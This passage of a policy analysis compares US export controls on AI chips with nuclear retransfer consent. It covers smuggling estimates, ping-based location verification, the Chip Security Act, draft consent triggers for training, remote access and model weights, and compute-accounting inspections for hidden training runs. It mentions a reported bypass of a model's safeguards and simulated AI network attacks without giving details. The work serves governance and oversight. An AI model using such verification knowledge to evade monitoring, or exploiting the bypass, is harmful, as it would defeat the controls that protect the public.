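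Controls on AI chips depend on the buyer's ownership as well as its location, whereas retransfer consent depends mainly on which government has jurisdiction over the item. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company operates. *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, dates this requirement to November 2023.

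BIS can attach conditions to a licence, for example on who may use the chips. Its officials also make end-use checks, visiting foreign buyers to see whether the goods are where they should be. Feldgoise adds that BIS draws on trade data, intelligence, tips from industry and voluntary disclosures. In 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities were secretly placing location trackers in high-risk shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

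Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export. One reason is money. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as "extremely constrained". Another reason, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out, is that export controls assume someone can verify end use and detect diversion after a sale, but do not provide the means to do so. The Energy Department had the same problem with US-obligated plutonium, because it had good records of what left the country but poor records of what happened to it afterwards.

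### Company licences and government promises

| | Nuclear retransfer consent | Chip re-export control |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The recipient government | The company or person that exports, re-exports or transfers the chips |
| Legal form | A promise in a bilateral agreement | US regulations and licence conditions, applied abroad |
| Duration | Set by the agreement, and can outlast it | As long as the regulation and any licence conditions stand |
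| Remedy | A cut-off of US nuclear exports after a material violation, unless the President waives it | Refusal of future licences, prosecution, or a ban on supplying the offender |
| Role of Congress | Reviews each agreement and receives reports on some retransfers connected with reprocessing | Wrote the underlying law but does not vote on individual licences |

The United States can change its chip rules much faster than its nuclear agreements. Both of the main 2026 chip rules took effect the day they were published, whereas Europe resisted new nuclear consent rights for 18 years. BIS can also impose new duties on the owners of chips delivered years ago.

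A later administration can quickly drop a regulation. About four months after issuing the AI diffusion rule, the US government announced that it would not enforce it. Neither the United States nor a company abroad can be sure that the current rules will last as long as the company's data centre.

### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on exports to China and Macau from 15 January. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for these chips. It now judges applications case by case if the chip is below two limits:

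- **Total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000.** TPP combines the number of operations a chip can perform per second with the number of bits in each operation.
- **Memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.** This is the rate at which the chip can exchange data with its memory.

Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. For scale, Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 TPP per chip.

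To get case-by-case review, the exporter must also certify several things about the sale:

- US customers have enough supply, and the exports will not delay their orders or take factory capacity from them.
- China and Macau will have received no more than half as much of the product, measured in TPP, as US customers have.
- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and prohibited parties will not get remote access.
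- The buyer screens its own customers and secures its site. The exporter must describe these measures and list any intended remote users with ties to China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- An independent US laboratory will test the chips before they leave the country.

For instance, if a company has shipped 400,000 chips of one model to US customers, it could export at most 200,000 of that model to China and Macau in total. The first certification is harder to check. The Institute for Progress notes that the rule gives no method for judging whether a Chinese order takes chips from American buyers. The institute proposes a method, and found only weak public evidence that selling existing H200 stocks at current prices would reduce the supply to those buyers.

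The laboratory can test a sample from each batch to confirm the chips' performance. This prevents an exporter from shipping a more powerful chip than the licence allows, but it does not help anyone find the chips later. The Chinese government makes no commitments, and BIS depends heavily on the buyer's assurances to the exporter about what happens in China, much as the Energy Department does under Part 810.

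The relaxation applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes that it will refuse re-exports of the same chips to China and transfers within China, including movements after delivery, the stage that nuclear retransfer consent governs. It applies the same presumption to shipments straight from a foreign factory, so chips made abroad have to enter the United States before they can qualify, which gives US officials a chance to check them.

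### The November 2026 rule on data centres in third countries

A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in a data centre abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users.

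Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by a US law firm, gives the threshold as 12 million TPP. At 15,800 TPP per chip, that is access to about 760 high-end chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

Data centres that share work over a network count together. If two linked sites each gave Chinese companies access to 400 such chips, their combined 12.64 million TPP would exceed the threshold, although neither site would exceed it alone.

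The licence requirement can arise long after the original sale. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the threshold to Chinese companies, its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer must get a licence, even if that party had no role in the purchase. The rule also removes the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of controlled US content. Part 810 has no such exemption either.

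Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that do not may face restrictions on future exports. In May, BIS had told operators that they did not have to stop using chips they already held. Morrison Foerster calls some of the new rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable". BIS may find it hard to penalise a foreign operator for past conduct, so the threat to withhold new chips probably matters more. Like the threat of a nuclear cut-off, it works only while the operator still needs US supply.

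The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force.

The rule also goes beyond regulating companies. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and will consider responding with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. Governments could therefore be penalised for failing to enforce US chip rules, even if they never agreed to enforce them.

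### How many chips reach China illegally

Tavenner cites "one estimate" that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but does not give its method. In the interview, Feldgoise refers to statistical models by the research group Epoch AI and the Washington think tank CNAS, which have both published their own ranges.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) measures smuggling in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI estimated the true total at 290,000 to 1.6 million (90 percent confidence), with a median of 660,000. A chip more powerful than the H100 counts as more than one equivalent, so this median could be consistent with 450,000 physical chips. However, nothing confirms that the two figures have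 the same source.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of cases that nobody has found. If half of all smuggled chips are in the known cases, the total is about 600,000. If only a tenth are, it is 3 million, well above Epoch AI's upper bound. Epoch AI says the documented total equals about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those sources. Smuggled chips would then account for 19 percent of China's total computing power at Epoch AI's lower bound, 35 percent at its median and 57 percent at its upper bound.

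Estimates for earlier years were even less certain. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024. One input was a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for export-controlled chips (CNAS, 2025). Stock figures from some sellers implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

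Trade statistics provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap could be due to smuggling, or to innocent differences in how the two countries classify goods or record shipments that pass through a third place. Epoch AI therefore says only that the pattern is "consistent with" smuggling.

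Despite these doubts, Epoch AI's lower bound is several times the tens of thousands of chips that the Carnegie Endowment judged enough for nuclear weapons modelling. The existing controls have not prevented diversion on that scale. But chip controls can tolerate losses that would be alarming for plutonium, since a few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb. Feldgoise describes the aim as finding and disrupting large smuggling rings, because preventing all smuggling would be impossible.

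### What location verification can do

Location verification means checking where an exported chip is. CSET researchers compared five approaches: inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory management tools, and electronic geolocation. They assessed whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and an electronic method called ping-based verification met all four criteria.

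In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore in 6 milliseconds, it is within 600 km of the server and cannot be in China. If the reply takes 60 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 km away, or it could be nearby on a slow network, so a slow reply only gives investigators a reason to look further.

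Physical inspection never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based verification in the more than 10 million scenarios that the CSET team simulated. The simulations do not show that either method is worth the cost, because nobody knows how many diversions the checks would deter. Feldgoise calls the size of that effect "unknowable" and says that pings have serious limitations. The team recommends physical inspection to supplement pings, especially for following up leads.

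Ansari recommends holding chips to a standard like that of IAEA safeguards. Tampering with the hardware would have to leave evidence, but it would not have to be impossible.

### The Chip Security Act

Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for reliably verifying whether a chip has gone to a prohibited destination. It would also have to make companies report, even without proof of smuggling, whenever the mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still where it was allowed to be, after reasonable time to check or repair it.

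Much would depend on which mechanism the department chose. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, pings and company attestations among the options. An attestation is only a company's word, so it would add little to the certifications BIS already collects.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, has two reasonable complaints about the committee's text. It calls for "periodic" audits but not random or short-notice ones, so a company could prepare for them. It also sets long deadlines, allowing a year for the first mechanisms when the original bill allowed 180 days, and stronger ones might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment.

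The act's main provisions are now close to a vote. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for adding a set of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The text released on 8 December requires businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The House had not yet voted but could do so that week.

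Other parts of the bill would give Congress power over advanced chip exports, which it now largely leaves to BIS. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said the bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. If Congress passes these provisions, a future administration could not remove them by regulation alone.

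### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when a reporter asked it to confirm the account.

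Independent researchers mostly support Foster on feasibility. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the US research institute IAPS, companies could add ping-based checks soon and fairly cheaply, using only software. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several methods that could be working in about a year. The association is right that nobody has run such a system across hundreds of thousands of chips, which supports introducing it in phases. The committee's text already limits the first mechanisms to "feasible and appropriate" techniques.

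Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* makes the stronger objection that a chip's location means little without context. A location ping from a server in Singapore would be the same whether the chip was running services for a US company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. But location checks would still expose chips that had left Singapore, and the November rule addresses use separately by requiring data centres to check who their customers are.

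*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, asks whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in US technology. A foreign buyer may not want its equipment to report to a server that another government trusts. CSIS also asks whether technical controls can replace enforcement by institutions. CSET's findings suggest that they cannot, because someone still has to investigate when a chip does not respond.

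### What a promise between governments would add

If a reseller in a partner country sends 2,000 chips to China without a licence, the United States can indict the reseller, but it may not be able to arrest anyone and cannot itself search the warehouse. Under the licensing rules alone, the partner's government has broken no promise. A consent clause modelled on Section 123 would make that government answerable for unauthorised re-exports from its territory.

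Washington has already tried weaker versions. In 2024 it created a general authorisation for approved data centres, which required the host country to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The AI diffusion rule would have let a country double its chip quota by making certain commitments to Washington. The November threat against countries that tolerate evasion also puts pressure on governments, but under it the Commerce Department decides what counts as tolerance, whereas a written clause could define that in advance.

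The nuclear wording would need changing for chips, because a government cannot honestly guarantee that none of 100,000 chips passing through distributors and resellers will leave the country without consent. It can plausibly guarantee this for reactors, since it has only a few and they are very hard to move. If every smuggled chip put the government in breach, few would sign, and those that did would have a reason to hide what they found. A better clause would require the partner to ban unlicensed re-exports, investigate suspected diversions within a fixed time and share the results, and would treat failure to do so, rather than the smuggling itself, as the breach.

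Shared records might be the larger gain. The 1987 agreement with Japan requires the two governments to exchange written notices of nuclear transfers, and similar notices could work for chips, using serial numbers. If the United States notified a partner of 10,000 chips and customs officers there recorded 9,600, the two governments would know within weeks which 400 to look for. Chips are easier to account for than nuclear fuel because each one remains a distinct object, so the governments would not need the formulas and substitutions they use for mixed uranium.

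No US law yet establishes the American half of such a register. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would allow the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every exported chip but would not require it to do so. Partners would also have to report later sales and retirements of chips, or the register would have the same gap as the US nuclear database.

A partner would expect something in return. Japan and Europe obtained long-term consent in their nuclear agreements, and chip buyers would probably ask for assured supply or standing permission to re-export to approved countries. The United States would then be less free than it is now to change the rules at short notice. Nuclear agreements take more than a year to negotiate on average, and a newer generation of chips may be on sale by then, so a chip agreement would need to put its performance thresholds in an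 annex that officials could update.

The promise would also be of little use if the government had no means of keeping it. Saudi Arabia's lack of comprehensive export control regulations, for example, would be as much of a problem for chips as for reactor parts. The United States could delay supply until the partner's export controls improved, as it did with Turkey's nuclear agreement. It could tie the size of each year's chip shipments to customs checks and prosecutions in the partner country, while BIS continued to license the companies.

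## Consent over training, remote access and model weights

Re-export rules control who receives a chip but leave a permitted owner mostly free to use it as they choose. For uranium, the United States also has a say over use, through its right to consent to enrichment and reprocessing. In an AI version of that right, training a very capable model would correspond to enrichment, and the resulting weights to plutonium made in a supplied reactor.

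The comparison is useful only if four things are true of AI chips:

1. Some uses are far more sensitive than the rest.
2. The supplier and the recipient can name those uses in advance.
3. Someone can observe them.
4. Someone can trace what they produce.

### Which uses are sensitive

A US government assessment supports treating large training runs as a special case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reported a consensus among government technical experts that models trained with 10²⁶ computational operations would "significantly reduce the barriers" to activities that threaten US security, such as making chemical or biological weapons. Most other uses of chips, such as recommending videos, carry no comparable risk.

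But running a trained model can also be dangerous, and it costs far less than training one. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite a British government test in which the best public models completed more than half of a simulated attack on a company's network. A full attempt cost about £65. Any clause based on the amount of computation would fail to cover an attack that uses so little, so consent over training would have to come with some control over who gets the trained model.

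Defining the sensitive use in advance is also harder for AI than for uranium. Enrichment to 20 percent is a physical property of the material, whereas BIS used total training computation as a "reasonable proxy" for an AI model's performance. One advantage of this proxy is that developers set a computing budget before they start, so they know in time whether they need to ask for consent. However, regulators can't tell a model's purpose from it. BIS gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that helps non-experts make weapons, and a specialised model like that might need much less computation than a general one.

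### Three draft triggers

A clause could borrow from the nuclear wording and from recent BIS rules. It might say that, without the supplier's prior consent, the recipient government will not permit:

- **Training:** the use of supplied chips to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations in total, counting later training and work split between sites.
- **Remote access:** the rental of supplied chips with a combined performance above 12 million TPP, directly or through intermediaries, to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country.
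- **Transfer of weights:** the transfer abroad, or to an unauthorised person at home, of weights trained on supplied chips above the training threshold, including modified versions.

The training trigger corresponds to consent to enrich. Providing remote access resembles enriching uranium for foreign customers, except that the customer never has to ship anything in or out. The trigger for weights corresponds to retransfer consent for plutonium. That trigger would have to count publication as a transfer, or a company could avoid asking for consent by posting the weights online.

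The thresholds for training and remote access are very different in size. Suppose a high-end chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds per day) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

An operator with 30,000 such chips would reach the training threshold in about 96 days. A customer renting 760 chips, roughly the November 2026 limit for remote access, would need more than ten years. The remote-access trigger would therefore apply to many customers who could never train a model large enough to reach the training threshold. That is defensible, because 760 chips can run a powerful model or train a specialised one, but it would give the recipient government many more customers to check.

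### The AI Diffusion rule

BIS wrote a version of each trigger into the AI Diffusion rule, which it published on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most capable unpublished models, to any country. Exceptions and licensing policies then divided the world into three groups:

| Destination | Advanced chips | Unpublished weights trained with 10²⁶ operations or more |
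|---|---|---|
| 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan | No licence for companies based there that make certain promises | No licence for companies based there |
| China, other arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Refusal presumed | Refusal presumed |
| Everywhere else | Approval presumed up to 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, with larger amounts for approved data centres | Refusal presumed, except for secure sites run by companies from the United States or the 18 |

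The rule would have let BIS raise a country's chip limit by up to 100 percent, from about 50,000 high-end chips to about 100,000, if its government gave assurances that it would protect the chips in line with US security interests. This offer was the part of the rule most like a 123 agreement, because a government would have made promises in return for supply.

The rule also applied US export controls to the weights of a model trained abroad if the model was above the threshold and US-controlled chips were a "major component" of the data centre. A French company could have sent such weights to a Japanese company under the exception, but would have needed a licence to send them to an Indian one. Section 123 treats plutonium from a US-supplied reactor in much the same way, except that the recipient government has agreed to the arrangement.

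The regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), from an archive of AI policy documents, keeps foreign-made weights under control even if someone later modifies them by fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) or quantization (storing the numbers less precisely to save space). The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that doing this work on uncontrolled chips would make no difference. The rule had no equivalent of the proportional method for mixed reactor fuel, so a model trained partly on US chips was either wholly covered or not covered at all.

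Buyers in the 18 favoured places had to sign a promise not to rent out their chips to companies based elsewhere for training a controlled model, unless BIS authorised it first. This was the closest thing to a consent requirement for training. The control on weights applied only when someone transferred them, so a company outside the favoured group could have trained a model above the threshold on its own chips, at home and for its own use, without triggering it. The chip limit would not necessarily have prevented this either, since a cluster of 50,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. An enrichment clause, by contrast, requires consent for enrichment itself, whether or not the enriched material leaves the country.

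### Why the rule was withdrawn and what replaced it

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. It said it was doing so because the rule had "stifled American innovation" (quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). Industry and US partners had also protested about the rule's effects, according to Morrison Foerster.

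At first, only guidance replaced the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), this included advice on preventing diversion and a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. The administration promised a new regime but did not settle its outline, and the old text remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. The November 2026 rule on remote access removed most of that text, including the control-list entry for model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the controls on chips made abroad with US technology.

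Of the three triggers, remote access therefore has the most support in current US rules. BIS will review licence applications for it case by case, without presuming refusal. The rule is also useful for drafting a clause, because BIS controlled the chips and did not need to treat computing time as an export in its own right.

### The June 2026 licence letter

The Diffusion rule deliberately placed no new restrictions on using a finished model over the internet. In June 2026, the US government restricted such use for 18 days.

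On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, a US AI developer, about its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model, including giving access to any foreign person, even one of its own employees in the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

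The letter gave no reason for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), but it threatened civil and criminal penalties. Mayer Brown cites public reports that a US company had warned officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards and access their full hacking abilities. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

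On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the controls, but only for Mythos 5. According to the second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the announcement that a licence "is no longer required" for either model. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July.

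The withdrawal did not settle the main legal question of whether a user who prompts a model and receives an answer has received an export. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that the same reasoning applies to Fable, because users never see its weights or code. Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. The essay answers that the rules do not treat releasing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct its source code.

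The essay has the stronger case under the existing rules. Mayer Brown points out that the Remote Access Security Act, then before Congress, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter, but the withdrawal may leave the court with nothing to decide.

The procedure for the Anthropic letter was much looser than the one for nuclear consent, which involves four agencies, a published finding and a waiting period. The head of BIS told a House committee that the letter had no interagency review and did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). Speed is useful when a model is already on sale and officials think it is dangerous. But the letter named two models that had already been trained and released, so it shows little about how a consent right over future training would work.

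Foreign governments and companies also learned how quickly they could lose access. Woodward and Rogoyski note that users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy, and they recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access. A consent clause could be part of that negotiation. The recipient would accept limits on training and transfers in return for US limits on cutting off access, such as advance notice and high-level approval. Japan obtained similar protection for its reprocessing in 1988.

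### Thresholds that go out of date

Unlike the enrichment needed for a bomb, the computation needed for a dangerous model falls over time as developers find more efficient methods. Suppose, for illustration, that it falls by three-quarters each year. A capability that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ next year and 2.5 × 10²⁵ the year after, well below the threshold in the draft clause. At any steady rate of decline, a fixed threshold eventually stops covering the models it was meant for.

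BIS expected this kind of change. The Diffusion rule let each approved data centre company install up to 633 million TPP per country in early 2025 and eight times as much by 2027. BIS intended these limits to stay about 12 months behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models, and planned to review the limits every year.

The rule's control on model weights loosened automatically as published models improved. It exempted any unpublished model less capable than the best published one, on the reasoning that nobody would steal a model when they could download a better one. But the rule did not automatically lower its threshold as training became more efficient, which would have been necessary to keep covering the same capabilities.

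Published models are already strong enough to make this a practical problem. In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had said it would publish. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest unpublished models did so in six or seven. Requiring US consent for transfers of model weights can protect that lead, but it does not affect what Kimi K3 can already do. The Diffusion rule would also have allowed a company to train a published model further, using up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, without making the resulting model subject to export controls.

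The best reply is to use the amount of computation only to decide who must report. A clause could require the recipient to notify the supplier of any planned training run above a low computation threshold, and to obtain consent only if tests during training showed specified abilities, such as breaking into well-defended networks. Efficiency gains would then matter less, because the tests would measure dangerous abilities directly. But both governments would have to trust the tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the science of such evaluations as in its early stages, and a recipient might not want the supplier's testers near its most valuable model.

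### Detecting an undeclared training run

Enrichment leaves uranium particles that inspectors can find long afterwards, but a chip used to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used for a permitted purpose, such as recommending videos, and its operator can delete the logs.

Scher and Thiergart examine what could replace physical evidence. Their main proposal is "compute accounting", which works in four steps:

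1. Inspectors establish how many AI chips a site has.
2. The operator keeps a register of what the chips do.
3. A verifier repeats a sample of the declared jobs and checks that the results match.
4. The verifier works out whether the unexplained chip time is enough to hide a forbidden run.

Suppose a site with 20,000 chips has to account for 90 days of use, or 1.8 million chip-days. If the verifier can confirm 1.5 million of them, 300,000 remain unexplained. That is about a tenth of the 2.9 million needed to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the site could not have done it alone. But ten such sites would have 3 million unexplained chip-days, which is enough if they can train one model together over a network. Scher and Thiergart treat such distributed training as a serious problem and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres as well.

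Scher and Thiergart also judge that repeating jobs would be difficult, because it requires a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets. In 2024 most of the methods they reviewed still needed years of development. But their assessment assumes that a well-funded government is trying to cheat. A friendly government supervising commercial data centres would have an easier task, since it can demand business records and question staff. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well. Hardware that reports or limits what a chip does could eventually help too.

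Supporters of a training clause can point out that US-obligated uranium carries no physical mark either, so suppliers rely on accounts. This is a good answer to the objection that nobody could tell whose chips had trained a model. It is less convincing on secret training, because nuclear inspectors can check the accounts against material they can weigh and sample, whereas a finished training run leaves nothing to measure. A large run is easiest to detect while it is happening, and one lasting 96 days would overlap with at least three monthly checks of the site's records and electricity use.

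### Weights can be copied

When a recipient ships plutonium abroad, inspectors can notice the shortfall in its stock at home. Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing.

Model weights can also be copied quickly. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would make a 2.8-terabyte file, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer in about 37 minutes. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave this ease of copying as a reason for its presumption of denial for most licences to export weights, since a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to a model's abilities. A right of return would be useless for weights because the recipient could send the file back and keep a copy.

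Model weights are also difficult to trace. A digital fingerprint can identify an exact copy of a file, but a little more training changes the weights and therefore the fingerprint. Distillation produces a new model with its own weights, and training that model may take far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The Diffusion rule covered modified versions of controlled weights, but probably not distilled models. A clause could cover distilled models by name, but it would still need a test for how much of a model's ability came from another model. There is no accepted measure of this, whereas plutonium can be measured in kilograms.

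Consent could still work for commercial transfers made openly. A cloud company that wants to host a model in another country has contracts, customers and a reputation to protect, so it would normally ask for permission if the law required it. Nuclear retransfer consent likewise governs only shipments that a government knows about, and states rely on physical security to prevent theft. Controls on weights would have to rely much more heavily on security. The Diffusion rule made secure storage a condition of its exception for weights held outside the favoured countries, and Scher and Thiergart consider keeping weights inside one well-guarded, closely monitored data centre promising.

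Weights also lose their value much faster than plutonium. A stolen model may be ordinary within a year or two, while plutonium-239 will be usable in weapons for thousands of years. The consent requirement for a particular set of weights could therefore lapse once a published model matched them, which would make the clause easier for recipients to accept. But a model that can help someone build a biological weapon remains just as dangerous after an equivalent is published, even though controlling it is no longer useful.

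## Inspection and return clauses for exported chips

Rights of inspection and return depend on physical objects, so they should suit chips better than model weights. Chips stay in racks in a particular building, where someone can count them, switch them off or take them away. The weights trained on them can leave a country in minutes without anyone noticing.

Fallback safeguards, however, do not carry over directly to chips. A fallback clause assumes that another inspector is already in place, but no international agency counts AI accelerators or checks how their owners use them. If the United States put a fallback clause into a chip agreement today, the clause would apply from the first delivery, with the fallback inspector as the only inspector.

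### Who could inspect

Counting chips is the easier half of the job. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 chips at a site have gone missing, and an inspector checks 300 serial numbers at random from the register. The chance of finding at least one gap is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

The inspector would have to read each number electronically from the chip, because a thief can move a label. Checking what the chips are doing is harder, and the four possible inspectors differ most in how much of that activity they could see.

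| Inspector | What it could see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier state | Whatever the agreement opens to it, plus its own intelligence | Few trained staff, and hosts may suspect spying |
| The manufacturer | The identity and location of its chips, if they report back | It would be informing on its own customers |
| A US data-centre operator | Customer records, computing time and power use | It sees only its own sites and earns money from the customers it watches |
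| A new international agency | Every declared site in every member state | It does not exist, and rival governments would have to agree on its powers |

The operator can best see how the chips are used. Cloud companies already record, for billing, which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity they draw. Ansari cites tests in which software identified AI training from such signals with 95 percent accuracy. Those tests assumed a cooperative operator, and nobody has systematically tried the software against customers who disguise their work.

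An operator that reports a large customer may lose that customer's revenue, so someone else has to audit its records. The US government could audit the records with far fewer people than it would need to watch the chips directly. It would still need more people than it has used for nuclear material, since its teams made only about three security visits a year under the nuclear agreements.

A new agency would have more legitimacy with countries that distrust Washington. For comparison, the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. They think intelligence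 services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. An agency could therefore start with the large sites, which are also the ones that can train the most capable models.

### A draft treaty's terms for tracking chips

Scher and colleagues wrote out the full text of a treaty with such an agency. Its tracking terms are the most detailed available model for a chip register:

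- Any connected group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility.
- Each country has 120 days to find these chips, move them into declared facilities and register them by location, type, quantity and, where available, serial number. It must update the register at least every 90 days.
- A country must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, at home or abroad. The agency has to approve the move, and inspectors may watch it.
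- Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the agency certifies their destruction.
- If the agency cannot verify how a facility is using its chips, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off.

The transfer rule goes further than nuclear retransfer consent because it also covers every move within a country. In return, the agency would normally approve transfers between members. It would normally refuse transfers to non-members, which gives governments a reason to join.

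The treaty is much more ambitious than an export clause. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the AI Diffusion rule, and the researchers concede that governments do not yet have the political will for it. But the register doesn't depend on the ban, and the United States and a single partner could adopt the same notices and updates for US-supplied chips.

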